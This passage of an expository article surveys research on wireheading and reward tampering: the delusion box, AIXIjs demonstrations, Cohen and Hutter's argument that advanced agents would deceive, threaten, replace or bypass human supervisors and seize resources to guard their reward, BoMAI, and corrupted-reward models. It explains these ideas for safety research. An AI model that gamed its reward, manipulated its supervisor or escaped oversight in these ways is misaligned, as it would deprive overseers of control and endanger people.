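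The other two agents face a conflict, because they can't use the box and watch for danger at the same time. The courier robot might first look for a safe situation, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. It might also make the honest delivery, unless that is too dangerous. For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that lets the true percepts through. If the agent lost its code, many prediction errors would follow in a complex world, so it has a reason to survive. But to learn what threatens it, the agent must look at the world, which also causes prediction errors.

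### What the arguments take for granted

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. For example, Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent needs fewer errors to discover the box than to identify its exact environment, because all environments with a box together have a larger starting weight than that one environment. But errors also eliminate some of the environments with a box, so the starting weight does not determine how many errors the discovery takes.

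The argument about reward is stronger because its threshold contains only $p$ and $\bar r$. The argument therefore holds for any belief, including AIXI's universal mixture. Hibbard notes that it also holds if the agent uses its single most probable model of the world instead of a mixture.

The starting weights do affect how the agent comes to believe in the box. Suppose it begins with $P(DB) = 0.001$ and repeatedly sends a program that should make the box produce a particular image. Without a box, that image would appear a quarter of the time. Each time the image appears, the odds of a box are multiplied by four. The probability is 0.80 after six matches, above the threshold for an honest reward of 0.5, and 0.94 after seven, above the threshold for 0.9. The agent gets this evidence only if it runs the trials. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that it has already explored enough to make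 $P(DB)$ as high as their argument requires.

Some agents never try the delusion box. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring rewards of 0 forever. If that policy never touches the box, AIXI may never test it. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built a small version of this case using his software of the same name, which runs approximations of universal agents in a web browser. The agent stands in the corner of a grid and believes that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stays in the corner for the whole run, although the grid contains no traps. A similar agent would leave a delusion box alone, but it would be useless for other tasks.

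The formal box is also unusually convenient, since the agent can use it from the first step. In practice, tampering may take time. If the agent needs $c$ of its next $m$ steps to reach the box, and earns nothing during them, then using the box is worth at least $p(1 - c/m)$ per step. The threshold becomes

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r - c/m}$$

If the honest reward is 0.5 and the agent spends a tenth of the horizon reaching the box, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.71. If the agent spends half the horizon getting there, the threshold reaches 1, and the argument no longer shows that the agent will use the box.

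### The wireheading demonstration in AIXIjs

Experiments on wireheading came slowly. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, knew of only one earlier experiment testing the theory's predictions, a demonstration in AIXIjs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still describes empirical demonstrations as limited.

In the demonstration, the agent moves through a maze that contains a dispenser, a square that gives rewards. The agent does not know where the dispenser is. The maze also contains a blue square. Once the agent steps on it, every later percept carries the largest reward the program can handle, roughly $10^{16}$. The agent plans by sampling possible futures up to six steps ahead.

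At first the agent searches for the dispenser normally. Once the blue square is within six steps, it stops searching and goes straight to the square. After that, every action earns the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent of this kind, so the outcome is unsurprising. The set-up also makes wireheading an easier choice than it is in the theory. In Ring and Orseau's setting, the maximum reward is 1, so high rewards obtained without the box can compete with it for a while. If an agent received 100 points per step without wireheading, a reward of $10^{16}$ would be worth pursuing at odds of one in a hundred trillion. Majha and colleagues also state that the agent knows the position of everything except the dispenser from the start. Its model apparently already includes the blue square's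 effect, in which case the demonstration does not test whether an agent would discover such an opportunity by itself.

Majha and colleagues reran the demonstration and added three other blue squares. One changes the reward function so that every state counts as the best possible. Another replaces all later observations with images of gold, which earn the highest reward. The last changes how the world produces observations, so that every square looks like gold. They also used causal diagrams to predict which kinds of tampering would attract an agent. An agent has a reason to falsify its observations if it computes its reward from them, but not if the environment sends the reward directly. This matches the difference between Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which can keep observing the world accurately, and their goal-seeking agent, which falsifies its observations.

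The simulated agents did not always notice that they could wirehead, but they did so consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. But Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon without also sampling more futures makes little difference. An agent with limited foresight may therefore keep collecting genuine rewards only because the blue square is too far away, so this behavior is not evidence that it would ignore a blue square within reach.

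## When a person supplies the reward

In the AIXIjs maze, a program produced the rewards. Hutter expected people to do this eventually. For many tasks they would have to, because nobody knows how to write a program that can judge whether an argument is good or a research plan is promising. Suppose a supervisor inspects the floor each evening and types a score between 0 and 1 for the cleaning robot. The reward then depends on the supervisor's eyes and opinions, the keyboard, and the computer that stores the score, and the robot may be able to influence any of them.

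### Early warnings

Hutter wrote in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers". He considered this a general social problem that successful AI would cause, rather than a flaw specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them.

He worried less about direct tampering. He thought AIXI might hack into its reward feedback if there were no people to manipulate and the reward served survival, but that it would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. This assumes that the hack harms the agent's chances of survival. But an agent can falsify its reward and still look after itself, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does when it sets its delusion box to give maximum reward and then guards its own code.

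Hutter also advised trainers to begin with simple tasks and to reward roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, which makes each reward as informative as possible. A yes-or-no reward carries one bit of information if it arrives half the time, but only 0.47 bits if it arrives one time in ten. However, this keeps the average reward for doing the tasks as intended near 0.5, so the agent could gain a lot by controlling the signal.

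Yudkowsky made his argument about AIXI's reward channel in 2005. A supervisor can correct an agent by withholding reward only while the agent has no other way to get it. The better the agent understands what determines its rewards, the more likely it is to find another way.

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued more generally that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise their own expected reward. People have other goals, so such agents will often act in ways that conflict with them. An appendix covers reward maximisers that are "ultraintelligent", I. J. Good's word for a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Making such a machine more capable does not bring its goal closer to those of the people who reward it.

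### Two explanations of the same rewards

Nearly two decades after his remark about hard drugs, Hutter reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. They find that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

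In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Michael Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so the argument does not depend on poor judgement by whoever gives the reward.

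In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, so called because it places the source of the reward closer to the agent's own computation, the reward is the number in front of the camera. Both models fit the agent's past rewards perfectly, so Bayes' rule has not changed their relative weights. Their predictions differ only in situations that have not yet occurred, such as one where a sheet of paper with another number covers the box.

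The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. One might object that an agent could consist of trained habits that happened to bring reward, with no model of where reward comes from. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks. But he asks us to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns reward in the current game, so fixed habits won't be enough. He thinks some difficult and economically valuable tasks are like this. Even if developers found a good policy by mutating programs at random, that policy would have to do the same reasoning as it went along. (Whether trained systems in fact aim at reward is an empirical question.)

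The agent must also not have a strong initial bias against the proximal model. Cohen expects a chess program to have one, because getting reward for winning is a much simpler explanation than getting reward whenever a computer on Earth records a win. But an agent that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. In the universal mixture, a proximal model that needs 10 more bits than the distal one starts with 1/1,024 of the distal model's weight. With 20 more bits, it starts with about a millionth.

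Designers might try to create such a bias. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But if the designers mark the false rewards by pressing a button, the agent can adopt the rule that its reward equals the number in front of the camera whenever nobody is pressing the button. This rule is slightly longer, but it fits all the agent's experience, including the marked examples. Cohen grants that enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too improbable to consider, and he wants researchers to investigate this.

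### The test with a sheet of paper

The agent can find out which model is right by putting a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. Cohen and his co-authors assume that an advanced agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. They also assume that the agent loses little reward by running the experiment.

A simple calculation shows when the experiment is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the agent's probability for the proximal model, $N$ the number of rewards still to come, and $\bar r$ the average reward for honest work. Let $c$ be the reward that the agent gives up by running the test. If the proximal model is correct, and the agent can then secure a reward of 1 at every step, testing pays when

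$$q\,N\,(1-\bar r) > c$$

Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, 10,000 rewards remain, and running the test means giving up one full reward. The agent then runs the test if $q$ is above 0.00025. A proximal model with a 10-bit handicap exceeds this threshold, but with a 20-bit handicap the agent runs the test only if it expects more than about 2.6 million further rewards. In an extreme case Cohen gives, an agent should not bother with a test if it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and values only its next five rewards.

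Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper displays 1. The reward is 1, as the proximal model predicts. Suppose also that the agent had favoured the distal model by 1,000 to 1, but thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the camera would misread the box in this way. The odds are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of the proximal model.

Neither assumption is certain to hold. Cohen designed an agent that does not plan this way and believes it could be safe for that reason, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do, unless their designers make a special effort to avoid it. The experiment may also be impractical. A chess program that can only choose among about 20 moves has no obvious way to run it, and a robot might lose future rewards if its supervisor catches it covering the camera. Cohen replies that an agent in the physical world has many options,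 and that a brilliant one can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

A human supervisor may even provide the evidence by accident. If the supervisor means to type 0.1 for a dirty floor but types 1, the robot receives a reward of 1. The robot then learns, without testing anything, that the reward depends on what the supervisor types.

### Deceiving, pressuring, replacing or bypassing the supervisor

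Besides the distal and proximal models, Cohen mentions a third, in which the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program reads the camera image. With a human supervisor, the modeled reward can also depend on the person's beliefs or choices, and each of these models suggests a different way to increase the reward.

| What the reward depends on | How the cleaning robot could increase it |
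|---|---|
| The state of the floor | Clean the floor |
| The supervisor's belief about the floor | Hide the dirt under a rug |
| The score that somebody types | Threaten the supervisor, or find a more lenient one |
| The score that the computer stores | Change the stored number |

Deceiving the supervisor leaves them in charge, so it works only until somebody discovers the deception. Pressuring the supervisor does not require them to believe anything false, but they know the score is wrong and have a reason to seek help. Replacing the supervisor avoids this resistance, though the robot then depends on the new person. Bypassing the supervisor makes human judgement irrelevant, provided nobody can repair the channel or switch off the robot.

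Experience can shift the agent's belief towards the later links in this chain. If the supervisor types 0.3 and the stored score then changes to 1, the reward follows the stored score, even though neither the supervisor's opinion nor the floor has changed. Changing the floor cannot show that the reward follows the floor rather than the stored score, because a cleaner floor affects the reward only through the supervisor and the computer.

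In many systems, developers use human feedback to train a reward function, a program that then calculates each reward in place of a person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt such a system. The agent can influence the feedback, so that the program learns to calculate the wrong rewards, or it can alter the program's code or output. People can easily see how these exploits would increase reward, so the paper finds no principled reason why an advanced system could not see it too.

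Whether a robot does honest work or tries to bypass its supervisor depends on its chance of success. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and then brings a reward of 1 at every step. If it fails, people switch the robot off and it earns nothing more. Over $N$ steps, the attempt is worth $sN$ and honest work is worth $\bar r N$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step. The robot therefore makes the attempt when $s > \bar r$. If honest work earns 0.6 per step, the robot keeps cleaning when its chance of success is 50%, but makes the attempt when the chance is 61%. It may clean floors for years and then stop because it has become more capable, even though its objective has not changed. Cohen similarly expects people to notice a modest attempt and turn the agent off, which would make such an attempt a poor way to obtain long-term reward.

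### Protecting the signal

Once the agent accepts the proximal model, it wants the camera to show a 1 forever. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy could always reduce the risk of asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans damaging the camera. The agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera, and would leave none for people to live on.

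An interviewer on Hear This Idea wondered whether the agent might settle for less, for example by sealing its surroundings and holding up sheets of paper. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. The agent has no reason to save energy unless someone builds a penalty for using it into its objective. He expects it to act even if it can only raise its probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If the agent receives one reward per second, weighs them all equally, and will get either all of them or none, this improvement adds about 28 million rewards in expectation.

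An impatient agent gains much less from this improvement. If the weight of rewards halves at every step, the improvement raises the total value of all future rewards by less than two millionths of one reward. An agent with nothing else to gain might still make it. But it would not spend 20 steps without reward on a plan to take over the world, because the rewards after those steps carry only about a millionth of the total weight. The argument therefore applies only to agents that give substantial weight to the distant future.

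The interviewer also asked why the agent wouldn't just rewrite its own code, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that if the agent thinks its reward depends on the number in front of the camera, changing its code does not count as success. He added that if it thinks the reward depends on a memory cell, it can set that cell to the maximum, but people might shut it down the next day. The interviewer remained unpersuaded, but his second answer does explain why an easy hack would not satisfy a far-sighted agent. The agent would still have a reason to protect the number that determines its reward, wherever that number is stored.

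The last two assumptions are that an agent could gain this much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. Cohen already assumes that intervention would be very difficult, since the agent would have to take over the world to make its reward secure, and this is his reply to the objection that tamper-proof wires or a shielded room would defeat the first assumption. The second is harder to assess. Unlike players in a board game, who have the same pieces, people would begin this contest in control of the power supply and might have other machines to help them. A large enough advantage in intelligence could outweigh all this, but the assumption leaves open how large it would have to be.

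The catastrophic conclusion depends on all six assumptions, but the basic ambiguity between the message and what it refers to requires far less. Cohen hopes that researchers will design agents that violate at least one assumption. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he also asks whether policymakers could ensure that nobody ever deploys agents that satisfy all six. In their article for The Conversation, he and Hutter suggest that governments could perhaps ban agents that use a lot of computing power to make long-range plans in places where there are people.

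Cohen and colleagues discuss several technical remedies, and have concerns about each:

- Myopia limits how far ahead the agent plans.
- Imitation learning trains the agent to copy people instead of maximising reward.
- Quantilization makes the agent choose at random among the better options in some trusted range, and not simply take the best.
- Risk aversion makes the agent avoid plans that might turn out badly.
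- Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do.

### The boxed myopic agent

Three years before this argument appeared, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presented an agent designed around the first remedy. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), still maximises rewards from a person, but its design aims to make power in the outside world useless to it.

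BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen. The operator reads each one, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and its operating system has a formal proof of correctness.

The interaction consists of episodes of $m$ steps each. At step $j$ of episode $i$, BoMAI considers only the rewards that remain in that episode:

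$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}\right]$$

If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer completes the episode by filling every remaining step with a reward of 0 before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after 40 of them and carry out some plan in the outside world. BoMAI loses up to 60 points, and the plan cannot earn it anything, because all the rewards of that episode are fixed before the operator reaches the corridor. An agent that counted the rewards of later episodes might accept the loss to gain more reward later. BoMAI has no reason to, which is what Cohen and his co-authors mean by "unambitious". In terms of the 2022 argument, the operator's room removes the incentive to take over the outside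 world, even if the agent could do so.

The operator is needed only to score tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, not for safety. If a program can score the task, it can replace the operator.

### Learning from a human mentor

BoMAI must learn how its actions affect its rewards, and exploring at random could be dangerous or useless. So it sometimes lets a second person, the mentor, choose every action for a whole episode. The probability of such an episode depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from it about the world and about the mentor's way of acting:

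$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain, which measures how much the episode is likely to change BoMAI's beliefs, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily BoMAI explores.

The first theorem shows that BoMAI needs its mentor less and less. Since $p_i \le \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, it follows that $p_i^2 \le \eta\,p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$. The product $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from the mentor in that episode, counting the chance that the mentor does not take part. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, and cannot gain more information than that in total. This leads to the bound

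$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the starting weights of the mentor's true policy and of the true environment. The denominator converts BoMAI's own expectation into an expectation about what will really happen.

A finite sum of squares does not limit the number of mentor episodes. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes would reach 14 after a million episodes and keep growing. The bound can also be enormous. If the true environment starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the right-hand side contains a factor of $2^{1000}$.

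Cohen and his colleagues also prove that BoMAI's predictions eventually become accurate, both when it follows its own plans and when it follows the mentor. It therefore eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any chosen margin. They call this human-level intelligence and suspect that BoMAI would do far better, because no human learns everything there is to learn from the same observations. The results require BoMAI to give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy from the beginning. That requires an immense collection of candidate models, which makes the agent impossible to run.

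### A world that stands still during an episode

The sealed room is not sufficient, because BoMAI might be wrong about what its reward is. When the door opens, the rewards are stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever that memory cell contains, even if somebody changes it later. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into arranging such a change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the correct one does. This is the same ambiguity between the distal and the proximal model, in a design meant to make it harmless. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that one cannot infer good behaviour from a diagram of what the agent can actually influence, because the agent acts on its own model.

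The proposed solution changes the starting weights of the candidate models. Each model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes to update the state of the outside world, but has only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode for predicting observations and rewards. A model's starting weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra cell lowers that weight.

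Nothing outside the closed room can affect it during an episode, so the correct model can treat the outside world as frozen and compute what happened there after the episode ends. A model in which the reward depends on the outside consequences of the current actions has to compute those consequences before it outputs the reward, which should take extra memory. Suppose the correct model needs 1,000 memory cells and the second model needs 1,010. The memory penalty then makes the second model about a thousand times less plausible than the correct one if $\beta = 0.5$, and ten billion times less plausible if $\beta = 0.1$.

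BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, and does not average over all of them. A model is "benign" if the quantity that it treats as reward does not depend on outside events that the actions of the current episode have caused. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode onwards, } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is always benign}\right] = 1$$

A severe enough penalty can therefore keep the risk of failure below any chosen level. The proof uses the ratio of the true model's starting weight to the combined weight of all models that need more memory. If this ratio is above $c$, the chance that those models keep returning to the top forever is less than $1/c$. For example, a ratio above 1,000 keeps the risk below 0.1%.

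This theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. To support the memory assumption, Cohen and his co-authors looked at agents with above-median scores on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The agents' memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems generally take more memory to model. It is weak evidence for comparing programs that all describe the same room and operator, because a clever shortcut might save more memory than modeling the outside world requires.

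### Objections to the boxed agent

The guarantee covers only the long run. In early episodes, BoMAI's most probable model may be both inaccurate and ambitious, and the memory assumption does not exclude such models. Cohen and his co-authors expect BoMAI to learn quickly that its rewards stop when the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible but informal, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, still makes only informal claims about this period.

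A more severe memory penalty also slows learning. It favours every model that needs less memory than the true one, including crude models that predict badly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a crude model that saves ten cells gets a ten-billion-fold advantage over the true model, and BoMAI has to collect enough evidence to overcome it. A lower starting weight for the true environment also loosens the bound on exploration. A more severe penalty would therefore reduce the long-run risk but lengthen the early period, in which the designers have no guarantee.

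The box also does not prevent BoMAI from manipulating the operator. BoMAI maximises the score that the operator enters, so it has a reason to give a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and his co-authors consider this failure tolerable because people can discover it and try again. If a solution proves faulty, a team of operators can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. Since BoMAI values only the current episode, it has no incentive to defend what it proposed earlier. But the operators still have to score every answer before they can test it outside the box. They would have to score a proposed cancer drug, for example, before any patient had taken it.

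"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator enters a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards, because it is indifferent to what happens there. The paper replies that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. An operator who receives a threat can do nothing outside, so the threat is hardly credible. This defence works if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out, but it does not protect an operator who unsuspectingly acts on bad advice. The theorem shows that BoMAI does not aim at effects in the outside world, but its answers may still cause harm there.

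## Separating the true reward from the reward the agent observes

BoMAI maximises the score its operator types, and its mathematics has no separate quantity for the score the work deserved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) includes both in one model. The true reward is the number the designer's standard would assign to what happened, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives.

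### The corrupt reward decision process

The model extends the Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In states where the reward signal works, the corruption function $C_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would.

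The agent sees its state and the observed reward, but doesn't know $\dot R$ or $C$. Everitt and his co-authors measure its performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows both and follows the best policy.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. It could observe these same rewards in two possible worlds. In the first, the kitchen reward is accurate, but the shower's true reward is 0. In the second, each true reward is one minus its value in the first, so the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.2.

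| Policy for ten steps | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world | Larger regret of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Stay in the shower | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Five steps in each | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The robot can limit its regret to 4 by dividing its time, but it cannot reduce it further. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's worst-case regret.

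The proof builds a mirror world for any given world by replacing $\dot R(s)$ with $1-\dot R(s)$ and $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$. The observed rewards stay the same, so the policy acts in the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t-m$, and the average of the policy's two regrets is

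$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(M-G) + \big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(M-m)$$

The policy's result $G$ cancels out of the average of the two regrets. The larger regret is at least this average, and $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Applying the argument to the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

### Limited corruption is not enough

An agent can learn the true reward only if it knows something about how the observed reward relates to it. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, such as the lab where they built the robot, and that at most $q$ of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least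 ½.

Two natural agents still fail under these assumptions. The first maximises observed reward, so it stands in the shower. The second maximises expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, which is also the idea behind value reinforcement learning. But even after visiting every state, it cannot tell which ones are corrupt, so it settles in the state that looks best given its starting beliefs. The paper constructs a class of worlds in which that state can have the lowest true reward while another state has a true reward of 1. The regret per step then approaches $1 - 1/|S^{\text{risky}}|$, or 0.99 with 100 risky states.

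This is a worst case. The second agent does as well as it can by its own beliefs, and if those beliefs are good, it may rarely meet such a world. But changing its objective from observed to true reward does not give it the evidence it lacks.

### Feedback from other states

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives information about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reward signal there is wrong, nothing contradicts it. Everitt and his co-authors call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states.

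Suppose each of three rooms deserves a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room garbles the reports that the robot receives there. The robot visits every room and hears reports about all three:

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reports from the kitchen and the hall both give the shower a reward of 0. At most one room is corrupt, so at least one of these reports is correct, and the shower's true reward is 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive only each room's report about itself, and all three of those are 1. It could not tell whether all the rooms are good or one of them is bad, or which one.

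In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can receive reports about it from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states, since accurate reports then always outnumber false ones. If every state meets one of these conditions, an exploring agent learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. If the agent maximises true reward, its regret per step then falls to zero.

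Careful human evaluations in the lab could satisfy the first condition. Stories about how people behave could satisfy the second, since a robot can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe any situation. Inferring the reward from a person's actions is a borderline case, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

The vote works only if the errors depend on where the robot is. A supervisor who is wrong about showers will give the same false report in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that handling such mistakes requires other assumptions.

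With enough cross-checks, an agent that maximises true reward has no motive to inflate the signal, because it gains nothing from a number it knows to be false. It may still end up in the shower by mistake if most of its evidence comes from there. The model also fixes the corruption function in advance, so the robot can visit a state where the sensor is faulty but cannot create a fault. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent's actions change the corruption, as with a delusion box.

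### Choosing at random among good states

If the agent has no second source of feedback, it can instead limit how hard it pursues the observed reward. The quantilising agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there.

To find its guarantee, let $|S|$ be the number of states and $|S^\delta|$ the number that reach the threshold. At most $q$ of these are corrupt, and in the worst case their true reward is 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta\,(1 - q/|S^\delta|)$. Since high rewards are common in the easy environments, $|S^\delta|$ is at least $(1-\delta)|S|$. The best threshold is then $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives

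$$\text{regret per step} \le 1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states reach it, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one. Its regret is at most about 0.06. If a quarter of all states are corrupt, the regret bound is 0.75, which is a weak guarantee.

Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, an agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race, though circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose among many ways of winning.

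They also tested the agent in AIXIjs on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt square and never averaged more than about 0.03 in true reward. The quantilising agent averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 with two goal squares, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. These averages are close to the 0.60 and 0.72 that an even draw among the goal squares and the corrupt square would give.

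The results with a single goal square are harder to explain. An even draw would give 0.45, but the averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The same two squares pass all three thresholds, so the agent's definition does not explain the differences.

The quantilising agent still selects states by their observed reward. Although it has no particular incentive to seek the highest signal, it does not avoid corrupt states, and if it randomly selects the shower, it stays there permanently. A related way to restrain an agent is to penalise it for departing from a trusted policy, as developers do with language models. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that this is unreliable for an advanced agent when the policy is only a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted actor would do.

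### Paying to see the reward

In the settings discussed so far, the agent always observes a reward, though perhaps a false one. In many tasks it may observe none, because producing a reward takes a supervisor's time or an expensive medical test. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent decides at each step whether to pay a query cost $c$ to see its reward. It maximises the total of all rewards, including those it never sees, minus its query costs.

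Suppose a cleaning robot knows that its old detergent earns 0.6 per step. A new detergent earns either 0.9 or 0.1 every time, with equal probability, and a query costs 2. Testing the new detergent once costs 0.1 in expected reward plus 2 for the query. Half the time, the robot discovers a gain of 0.3 for each later step. With $N$ steps left after the test, testing pays when

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.3 \times N > 2.1$$

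which means more than 14 steps. Trying the new detergent without looking at the reward would cost 0.1 and teach the robot nothing.

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, by choosing whichever action might turn out to be best. This doesn't help the robot decide when to query, because the same action without a query always scores $c$ higher. The robot has to work out how much the information will be worth later. In a simple repeated choice like this one, an optimal agent queries for a while and then stops for good, because each step without a query leaves its knowledge unchanged and leaves less time to use new information.

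In larger environments, the agent should also consider where a query could change its decisions. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) points out that if every route to the goal shares the same first steps and then forks, the agent should query only at the fork, because it has to take the earlier steps whatever their rewards are.

Learning is slower when the agent incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward. Krueger and colleagues note that, in the worst case, regret over $n$ repeated choices then grows as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when the agent sees every reward without penalty. Over a million choices, this is 10,000 compared with 1,000, before constant factors. An agent that sees every reward without penalty loses little by comparing two nearly equal options, but the penalty for a query is the same however close the options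 are.

This agent has no incentive to make the display read 1, because its total already includes the rewards it does not see, and a false reading would only corrupt the information it queries for. It does have an incentive to reduce the penalty for each query. Once it is confident about its task, it also prefers that nobody check its work if the check would lower its total.

### Why an unseen reward is not a zero

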